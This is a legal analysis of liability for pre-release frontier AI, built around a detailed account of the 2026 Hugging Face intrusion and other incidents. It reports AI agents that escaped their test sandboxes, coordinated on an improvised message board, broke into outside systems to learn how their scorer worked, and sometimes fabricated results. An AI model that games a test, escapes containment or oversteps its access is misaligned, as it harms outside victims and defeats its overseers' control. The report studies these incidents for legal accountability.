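# Strict liability for pre-release and beta deployments of frontier AI systems

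## What is a pre-release AI system, and what do fault and strict liability mean?

A pre-release AI system is a model, or a product built on one, that its developer runs or lets others use before general release, when any customer can get it as a finished product. The term matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build. These companies test a new model on their own machines, have their staff use it for work, give outside evaluators access and often release an early version to chosen customers or the public. People can get hurt at any of these stages. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models being tested inside the company got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

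Tort law, the part of private law that lets injured people sue for compensation, determines who pays for harm like that. Its two basic standards are negligence, under which the developer pays only if it was careless, and strict liability, under which it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Most of the debate concerns the United States, where negligence is the starting point. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

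### The stages before general release

Developers skip some stages and run others side by side. Liability depends on who can use the model, whom it can hurt, and whether its developer can still withdraw it.

| Stage | Who can use it | Who can be hurt | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | Research and safety staff | The developer; outsiders, if the model gets out of the test environment | Yes |
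| Internal use for work | Employees, and other AI systems in the company | The developer and its staff; outsiders whose systems the model can reach | Yes |
| Outside evaluation | Evaluators under contract, government institutes | The evaluator; outsiders, as in internal tests | Yes, while the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Limited preview | Selected partners | Partners, their customers, outsiders | Yes |
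| Public beta | Anyone who accepts the terms | Users and the people around them | Yes |
| Experimental open-weight release | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | No |

The first two rows together make up internal deployment, the use of a model inside its developer's own company. This stage can last a long time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before outsiders got access. Some models are never released. According to OpenAI (2026), the main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, and that it deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

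Internal tests carry a risk that finished products mostly avoid, because developers have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do. One common tool is a "helpful-only" model, which complies with every request, including harmful ones. Using models for work inside the company adds a different risk. Employees want the model to have access to the company's code, computing clusters and tools, and safeguards often make a model less capable, so Stix and colleagues expect pressure to loosen them in-house. They admit this is partly guesswork, since companies publish very little about what their internal models are allowed to access. When a released product misbehaves, users notice and the company often fixes it, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no comparable outside check on a model that only employees see.

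The system card (a technical and safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's path from training to limited release. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff got an early version on February 24, 2026. Outside groups, including government bodies, then tested the model for dangers such as cyberattack and loss of control. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems by itself, and Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners, for defensive security work only, instead of selling it generally. The stated purpose of the 24-hour review was to guard against damage to Anthropic's own infrastructure. A company has reason to prevent such damage even without the threat of a lawsuit, so liability matters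 for damage to other people's computers.

Outside evaluators used to get late and limited access to frontier models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates these models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, using a programming interface to reach the final model and a "railfree" version. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no frontier company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, the minimum under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers have since begun to offer closer access. Six staff from the safety lab Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Anthropic has announced employee-like access for a METR team (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

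Tests run by an evaluator can harm third parties, as the developer's own tests can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the model with its cyber safeguards deliberately turned off.

A limited preview extends access to selected companies that want to use the model as well as test it. The GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026 was typical in making partners both customers and test subjects. OpenAI gave the models to trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the US government, some weeks before everyone else. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI told them to expect safeguards that sometimes blocked legitimate work, partly because it wanted to find out how often that happened. A developer can also end a preview.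 Anthropic's vetted partners lost access to Mythos 5 when the model came under US export controls, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company later restored access for a set of US organizations.

In a public beta, ordinary users get the model under a label such as "beta", "experimental" or "research preview". OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview in November 2022. The developer still runs the model on its own servers and can therefore watch for problems, change the model's behavior or cut off a user.

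A developer gives up that control when it releases a model's weights, the numbers set by training, because anyone with a copy of them has the model. Anyone with modest skill can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy by training it a little further. Ramakrishnan calls such a release irreversible in effect. A developer that finds a flaw the next day can publish a better version, but it cannot fix or recall the copies already downloaded. Developers still release weights experimentally. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version, while it watched for misuse. In September 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published the weights of a model it named V3.2-Exp, for "experimental". A developer also loses control if somebody steals the weights of an internal model, which changes the "yes" in the first row of the table to a "no".

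### Negligence and the cost-benefit test

A claimant in negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a tester leaves a network connection open, and a model under test uses it to reach a printing company and wreck its presses.

A negligence claim first requires that the developer owed the printer a duty of care, which is easy to show here. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone owes reasonable care to anyone whose body or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The duty is much narrower for emotional distress and purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan thinks that if a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer, the customer could recover nothing under existing negligence law.

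Breach means the developer failed to take reasonable care, here by leaving the connection open. Causation means this failure led to the harm, and the harm was of a foreseeable kind. The presses would have survived if the tester had closed the connection. Damage is the actual loss, here the ruined presses.

Breach is usually where the fight is, and American lawyers have a formula for it. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

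B < P × L.

Suppose a developer is about to test whether its new model can break into computers. A physically separate network for the test would cost $200,000. Without one, there is a 1-in-100 chance that the model escapes and does $50 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage (P × L) is $500,000, which is more than the cost of the network (B), so skipping the network is negligent. If the network cost $800,000, skipping it would be reasonable, and outsiders would bear the whole $50 million loss if the model escaped.

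(Strictly, P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. A network that cut the risk only from 1% to 0.7% would save 0.003 × $50 million, or $150,000, and the developer could reasonably refuse to spend $200,000 on it.)

Courts rarely do this calculation with real figures, and nobody knows P or L with any precision for a new kind of model. Instead, they look at evidence such as expert opinion, safety statutes and industry practice. A developer is likely to be found negligent if it ignores an industry safety standard, but following every standard in a young field may well count as reasonable care, even if the model goes on to do enormous damage.

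### Strict liability and product liability

Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove that the defendant's activity caused the damage, but does not have to prove breach, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In the $800,000 example, the developer pays the $50 million even though skipping the network was a sensible decision. Classic examples of activities subject to strict liability are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. It is legally contested whether testing a frontier model could count as a similarly dangerous activity.

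Product liability is a separate body of law for makers and sellers of defective products. People often call it strict, which is accurate for manufacturing flaws, such as a crack in the glass that makes a bottle explode. For a bad design or a missing warning, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer at an acceptable cost, which is close to a negligence test. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe product liability as a mix of standards that varies from state to state.

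Two things limit the use of product liability for pre-release AI. Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The doctrine also depends on someone selling or distributing something, so even if AI models are products, it does not cover internal deployment, stolen weights or, in Ramakrishnan's view, many open-weight releases. The printer with the wrecked presses would face the second problem, because the developer had not put the model on the market. The fact that the printer never bought anything would not on its own prevent a claim, since bystanders can sue over defective products.

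### Four cases, and the difference consent makes

Four cases cover most of the ground:

- Case A: a model in an internal test damages an outsider's systems.
- Case B: a partner in a limited preview suffers damage from the model it is trying out.
- Case C: a user of a public beta is injured.
- Case D: someone misuses an experimental open-weight model to injure a third party.

All four are plausible. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a version of A in which researchers test a model by asking it to write a computer worm, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and spreads to millions of machines. In B, a software company might give a preview model access to the company's database and lose the database as a result. Something like C, but much milder, has already happened. Operator, an agent that OpenAI offered as a research preview in 2025, bought $31 worth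 of eggs on a user's credit card without being told to buy them. In D, a criminal might download the model's weights, remove its safeguards through further training, and use it to attack a hospital.

The partner in B and the user in C freely agreed to use an unfinished system and expected to benefit from it. They can protect themselves by keeping the model away from anything they cannot risk losing or, if they have the bargaining power, by getting the developer to promise to cover their losses. Such consent has some legal weight. A contract can sometimes limit the duty of care, and under the doctrine of assumption of risk, a person who knowingly and freely accepts a danger may lose part or all of a claim.

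The printer and the hospital are outsiders who did not choose to use or test the system that harmed them. They had no terms to read or price to negotiate, and most likely had never heard of the model. The developer, or the criminal, imposed the whole risk on them, and if the law denies them compensation, they in effect subsidize somebody else's research.

Consent is a matter of degree, though. The large company with lawyers in B consents more meaningfully than the person in C who clicks "accept" on a beta. Consent also binds only whoever gives it. If a bank's preview agent wrecks a supplier's computers, the supplier is as much an outsider as the printer in A.

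A and D may call for different rules even though the victims in both are outsiders. In A, the developer chose the test, built the containment and can switch the model off. In D, the injury results from a criminal's misuse of the model, which the developer cannot switch off. Courts often refuse to hold a defendant responsible for a third party's misuse if the defendant could not have foreseen it.

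### The question

Should the pre-release stage carry a stricter liability rule than general release, the same rule, or a lighter one?

The case for a stricter rule before release is that the developer knows least about its model then, often runs it with the safeguards off, and can harm people who get nothing from the experiment. The case for a lighter rule is that tests and previews let developers find dangerous flaws while few people are exposed, and a rule that makes testing expensive could lead them to test less. Someone who wants the same rule before and after release can answer both sides that negligence already adjusts to the situation, since reasonable care demands more of a developer running an untested model without safeguards than of one running a proven model.

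Any rule that treats pre-release and released systems differently must define where one stage ends and the other begins. At present, developers largely decide this themselves by choosing when to call something a beta and when to drop the label. A preview need not lead to general release. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1, like its predecessor Mythos 5, to a small set of vetted organizations. If the pre-release rule were lighter, a developer could save money by keeping the "preview" label on a product for years, and if it were stricter, the cheapest response might be to declare the model finished early.

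## What harm have unreleased and preview models caused so far?

Almost all the known harm from pre-release AI systems has been to computers and data. The worst disclosed case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The others range from break-ins at Australian government websites to an unwanted grocery order, and none involves an injured person or a wrecked machine.

### The Hugging Face incident

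According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began during an internal run of ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a small number of staff used, both without the filters that stop its released products from helping with attacks. The models worked as agents, meaning copies that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI intended each agent to stay in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access.

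The sandboxes failed to contain the agents, which on July 8 started reaching the internet and exchanging notes on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into the production systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers. The research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol agents also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

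The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) first reported that they were looking for the solutions, but METR later concluded that they mostly wanted details of how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as set. Most had already found the right answer by a shortcut, but they expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

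Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the corrected figures as about four and a half days in total, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems, with roughly 17,600 actions.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and announced on July 16 that an AI agent was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's security staff to the company's own agents. On July 20 the two companies shared information about stolen credentials and realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed it publicly on July 21, ten days after the break-in began.

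There had been signs for weeks. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected odd network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after agents had crashed an internal server, staff found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff fixed the security holes they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7.

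OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning and flags misbehavior, but it covered most of the company's internal coding agents and not this test. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. All this may or may not amount to negligence, but a claimant would start with an unusual amount of evidence that the defendant itself had published.

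### What the agents took, and what it cost

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys for its internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a large private file from a user's account and copied some private data into public datasets, where outsiders could have read it. Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents had reached. The agents altered a private code repository, but the change never reached a product. Quartz (2026) reported that Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also used four accounts on four other companies' services, two of them only to read what was there.

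The only published cost estimate seems to be for OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI staff told a security conference in early August that the investigation had used 3 million GPU hours (hours of AI chip time). Experts interviewed for *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) valued that at $4 million to $15 million, depending on the type of chip, and considered about $7 million a safe estimate. Some of this may not be extra spending, since OpenAI could have diverted the chips from research.

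Hugging Face's loss would be the important number in a lawsuit, but there appears to be no public figure for it. The company had to contain the intrusion, replace credentials and reconstruct thousands of actions. Commercial AI tools blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so it used an open model on its own machines. A court might treat these costs as purely financial because nothing physical broke.

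### The response

Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI on July 28 to publish the complete record of what its models had done and to commit $100 million in computing power to cybersecurity research. When TechSpot covered the demands, OpenAI had agreed to neither. OpenAI is a Hugging Face customer, and after the incident it gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity program. Business ties like these may make a victim reluctant to go to court.

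State governments were less forgiving. In a letter of August 3, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect staff who reported problems, and stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it ran them safely. The letter was not a court order. The attorneys general argued that OpenAI had known of the danger, citing press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that an agent had left notes on escaping the company's controls. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced on August 24 that the state had since issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken Alabama's consumer-protection laws.

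METR published its assessment on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

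OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13. The review excluded earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, although METR reports that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the text notes. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. It also admits that some of its drafting decisions were affected by concern that companies might not invite outsiders in again. The report is useful evidence of what the agents did, but METR did not investigate whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care.

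At least two lawsuits over the incident followed, neither from a company that the agents had broken into. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. LASST accuses the company of breaking California's anti-hacking law and wants a court order against further unauthorized access, but no damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). LASST also relies on AB 316, a California statute that bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

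California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. He wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and the return of money that people and organizations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

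As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Hugging Face or any other company whose systems the agents had entered had claimed damages or reached a settlement. No court has therefore had to decide whether a developer owes compensation for a test that went wrong.

### Other incidents

The most serious of the other cases happened in Australia. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admits that its models accessed government websites without authorization in June, during internal training and evaluation. One was a Medicare data portal that held private information, though the agents did not reach individuals' medical records (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI discovered the breaches in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address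 (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). It has since apologized and promised money for the country's cyber defenses.

LASST's complaint also lists a May attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a library of shared software. In California's suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public knows little about most of those episodes, and some may not have harmed anyone.

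Other companies have had such cases too. Anthropic searched its records after the Hugging Face incident and found three cases in which its AI had done something similar, Forlini reports. Meta made a comparable admission, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Even before July, METR had documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to the news site The Decoder. METR counted misbehavior rather than harm, including fabricated results as well as escapes from sandboxes.

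Losses from previews and betas have been much smaller, as far as anyone knows. The best-known example is still Operator's $31 egg purchase.

The cases with a known victim and a known kind of loss sort as follows.

| Incident | Stage | Victim | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal test | Outsider, and some of its customers | Private data, credentials, cost of the response |
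| Four accounts on other services, July 2026 | Internal test | Outsiders | Unauthorized use of the accounts |
| OpenAI's research systems, July 2026 | Internal test | The developer | An outage, repairs, investigation costs |
| Australian government websites, June 2026 | Internal training and testing | Outsider | Unauthorized access, including to a portal with private data |
| Operator's egg purchase, 2025 | Public beta | User | $31 |

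Nearly all the damage to outsiders comes from internal tests. The table has no cases from limited previews or experimental open-weight releases, but their absence is weak evidence that those stages are safe. A partner company that loses a database during a preview can settle the matter under its contract without telling anyone. With open weights, the developer cannot see what people do with their copies. The table also has no physical injuries. Several lawsuits blame ChatGPT for suicides and violence, but they concern a product that has been on general release for years.

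### How risky is a test?

The cost-benefit test for negligence requires a probability of harm, and these incidents don't provide one because nobody publishes how many tests went well. Eighty losses of control at OpenAI would be a rate of 8% in 1,000 test runs but 0.008% in a million, and those rates would justify very different precautions.

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the Hugging Face test and that about 700 of them joined the attack, so the share was between 0.7% and 7%. But the agents found one another on the message board and pooled their work, so this was a single accident involving 700 agents, and it might not have happened without the message board.

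The rate also depends heavily on the safeguards. When OpenAI reran the hacking tasks with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. This somewhat supports treating internal tests as more dangerous than released products, but it comes from the company's own experiment on one type of task.

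Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the developers, who find cases mainly when they search for them. Anthropic found its three in a search prompted by someone else's accident. On July 28, OpenAI reported that its review had found a few accounts accessed in other evaluations, and it discovered the Australian breaches only in August. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to give the state details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI's prominence in the table may therefore partly reflect how hard it has searched, and how hard others have pressed it, since July.

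Some victims may not know they were harmed. Hugging Face's security team caught the intrusion and could reconstruct it, but it still took until July 20 to connect the attack to OpenAI. A small business attacked by the same model might never have noticed, or might never have learned whose model it was.

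## When a model under test harms an outsider, who pays under negligence law?

Under current US law, the developer pays if the outsider can prove that the developer's carelessness caused physical damage. The outsider usually bears the loss if the developer was careful, or if the model only copied data and wasted people's time.

### The printing company's claim

In the earlier example, a model under test wrecked a printing company's presses through an open network connection. Ramakrishnan argues that the ordinary duty of care protects the printer even though the developer never released the model. That duty can also cover harm from other people's crimes. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a suit over a death in the 2001 anthrax attacks, Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory had to guard against the theft and misuse of the anthrax it worked with. A developer that stores a dangerous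 model carelessly could owe a similar duty to people harmed by someone who steals it.

To prove breach, the printer has to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects the argument to be about testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Industry norms are still forming, so it is harder to show that a developer fell short of them. But the printer doesn't have to explain what went on inside the model. In lawsuits over car design, courts look at the manufacturer's policies, decisions and accident rates, and Ramakrishnan expects them to do the same with AI. The evidence in the printer's case would cover who left the connection open and whether anyone was monitoring the test.

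Since only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, a developer doesn't escape liability just because nobody could have guessed which flaw the model would exploit. Until recently, a developer could have argued that no model had broken out of a test and attacked an outsider. Calo told the news agency AFP that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Google has since revealed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May, and Anthropic has disclosed four cases of unauthorized access.

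Causation is simple in this example, so the printer can claim the cost of the presses and the profits it lost while they were out of action.

### Stolen data and lost working time

The printer gets its lost profits because they follow from damage to its own property. A customer whose catalogs arrive late would probably get nothing. Under the economic-loss rule, there is generally no duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss without a contract or some other special relationship. In the classic case, *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a ship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship couldn't use the ship during the repairs. The charterer could not recover its losses because the propeller belonged to somebody else. One reason for the rule is that a single accident can cost many people money, and courts worry about liability with no clear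 limit.

The rule is a serious problem for victims of hacking. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps getting into a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends a lot of money working out what is happening and protecting itself. He thinks tort law currently offers the company no redress.

He cites *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former Intel employee sent mass emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff. Intel sued for trespass to chattels, meaning interference with movable property, and complained that the emails had wasted its employees' time. California's supreme court ruled against Intel because the emails had not damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Copied data raises a similar difficulty, since the owner still has the original.

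Most of Hugging Face's known costs are of this type, including rebuilding the affected servers and hiring outside forensic specialists, as Cameron reports in *The five-day gap*. The company could argue that running code on its servers and altering a repository damaged its property, and a court might agree, at least about the rebuilding. The copied private code might also support an intellectual-property claim, but in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, Ritti (2026) calls it an open question whether developers are liable for what autonomous agents copy.

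Ramakrishnan wants courts to close the gap by recognizing a new duty for developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. In the database case, courts would use anti-hacking law to define the duty. His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising its employee, even though the loss was purely financial. That case involved a human employee whose past behavior should have warned the bank, so a court would have to extend it to cover a model. Until a court does so, a hacked company may recover nothing even if it proves the developer was careless.

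### Why anti-hacking laws may not help

Anti-hacking statutes cover the kind of loss that negligence law leaves out. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets victims who meet its conditions sue for the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in. But the defendant must have accessed the computer intentionally, and the act expressly rules out suits for negligent software design. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the July break-in would probably have violated the act if a person had done it. The firm thinks the position is uncertain because no person was directing the agents.

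Someone who orders a dog to attack is responsible for the attack only because they intended it. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to OpenAI, which did not know what its agents were going to do. As for whether the model itself could have intent, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP that courts have never had to find intent in anything that isn't human and probably aren't ready to. Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed either, since the company would have to have been at least reckless. Trespass to chattels also requires intent, as well as the damage that Intel couldn't show.

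The nonprofit LASST is trying to get around this in its suit against OpenAI. California's computer-crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access. LASST alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It argues that OpenAI disabled the agents' safeguards and then set them tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

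The California statute AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove that somebody at the company knew.

Repeated accidents would make intent easier to prove. In tort law, a person who acts while substantially certain that a result will follow counts as intending it. If a developer's agents broke into other companies' computers in nearly every run and the developer kept running them, it would have trouble arguing that the next break-in was unintended.

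### Employees and models

Gabriel Weil, a University of Houston law professor who favors strict liability, points out that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face (eNCA). Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. But the doctrine applies only if the employee committed a tort, and a model can't commit one because it is not a legal person. A developer can therefore reduce its liability by giving a dangerous job to a model instead of a person.

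Some scholars would remove this difference by treating models as employees for this purpose. Ramakrishnan sees little conceptual difficulty in doing so for deliberate wrongs, because an agent that pursues goals can have intentions in the relevant sense. He also admits that this would let victims recover some losses that negligence law does not compensate.

He objects that the approach focuses on the model's conduct when the developer's conduct should decide the case. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe because its developer gave it a bad database. The model may have behaved reasonably on the information it had, but the developer is still at fault. A "negligent" model is also hard to define. One could compare its error rate with that of human professionals, but this no longer works once most of the professionals use the same model.

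These are good objections to replacing negligence with vicarious liability, but they are much weaker against adding it for break-ins, because no one needs an error rate to recognize a break-in. A developer might argue that the break-in was outside the model's job, as an employer would if a worker did something unrelated to theirs. That argument would have been weak in July, since the agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on the test OpenAI had set them.

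### Weil's two problems of proof

Weil also argues that even a victim with the right kind of loss will often fail to prove negligence. One difficulty is that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", as he writes in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. In those cases, he says, there is no reasonable precaution that a court can fault the developer for omitting.

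Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead at all can be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also searched for AI developers that had defended a lawsuit by calling their model's dangerous behavior impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers who were sued all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

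This reply is easier to accept for released products than for tests. There is no good reason to sell a drug that is too harmful for anyone, but a developer can learn from a hacking test how dangerous its model is before anyone else can use it. A jury could reasonably decide that the test was worth the risk. If the developer also took every sensible precaution, it wasn't negligent, and better evidence won't help the printer. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. For case A, that is a more serious worry than the difficulty of finding evidence.

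The other difficulty Weil raises is causation. The printer has to show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the damage. If the developer skipped a week of safety checks, for example, the printer must prove that the checks would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or called off the test. This may be guesswork when nobody fully understands the model.

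Ramakrishnan gives this argument more credit, but he shows that courts often relax the rules when the usual standard of proof would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. Three of his cases illustrate how:

- In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman fell fatally ill after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could be sure that the excess was to blame, because the normal dose might have done the same. The court held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.
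- In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. California's supreme court made the motel prove that a lifeguard would have made no difference.
- In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain didn't turn back for a sailor last seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. The shipowner had to pay in full, although a search might well have failed.

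*Haft* seems especially useful to the printer. The motel carelessly had no lifeguard, who would also have been a witness, and that was why nobody knew what had happened. A developer that runs dangerous tests without proper monitoring or logs is in much the same position as the motel.

But the defendants in these cases had plainly been careless, and Ramakrishnan himself says that claimants get leniency on causation because they have strong proof of breach. A printer with thin evidence of both breach and causation can't expect much leniency. Weil's causation problem is also a real obstacle only for some types of carelessness. It matters if the developer did too little safety testing or training, because the effect of doing more is uncertain, but hardly matters if the developer left a connection open.

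### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

To make breach easier to prove, Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case would go to a jury, which could find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. A model would count as malfunctioning if it did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, or if it violated a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

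The negligence doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that doesn't normally happen without it. According to Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, without examining the car's data (Axios).

The rule would be especially useful to claimants suing AI companies, because they may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and may still own shares in those companies. Independent evaluators need the companies' permission to do their work.

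The older version of *res ipsa* requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and internal tests fit it well. Ramakrishnan thinks control is of little help in analyzing most AI accidents, but in case A the developer controls the model, the task, the computers and the monitoring.

Developers run hacking tests to see a model do things that would be crimes outside the laboratory, often with its safeguards off. An attempted break-in during such a test is therefore weak evidence that the developer was careless. A sensible malfunction rule for tests would instead infer carelessness from the model's escape, which would work only if escapes usually result from carelessness. Nobody outside the companies has the figures to check whether they do.

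### The July 2026 facts

OpenAI's best argument is that its agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) suggests that the company may not have been negligent if the flaw was not reasonably evident to it. But the post discusses English law and doesn't consider OpenAI's internal warnings.

The case for negligence rests mainly on those warnings. The law professor Peter Salib says on a podcast that whoever spotted the improvised message board in late May deleted it without raising an alarm (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026, *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications*). He mentions a possible excuse, that the employee may have thought only one agent was involved. But he also suspects that staff stayed calm because agents were constantly trying to get out, which would be damaging for a jury to hear.

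OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on July 7 even after two more warnings. It had also known in principle what such a model could do. Platformer notes that OpenAI's safety framework, updated in April 2025, classifies the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems as a "critical" risk.

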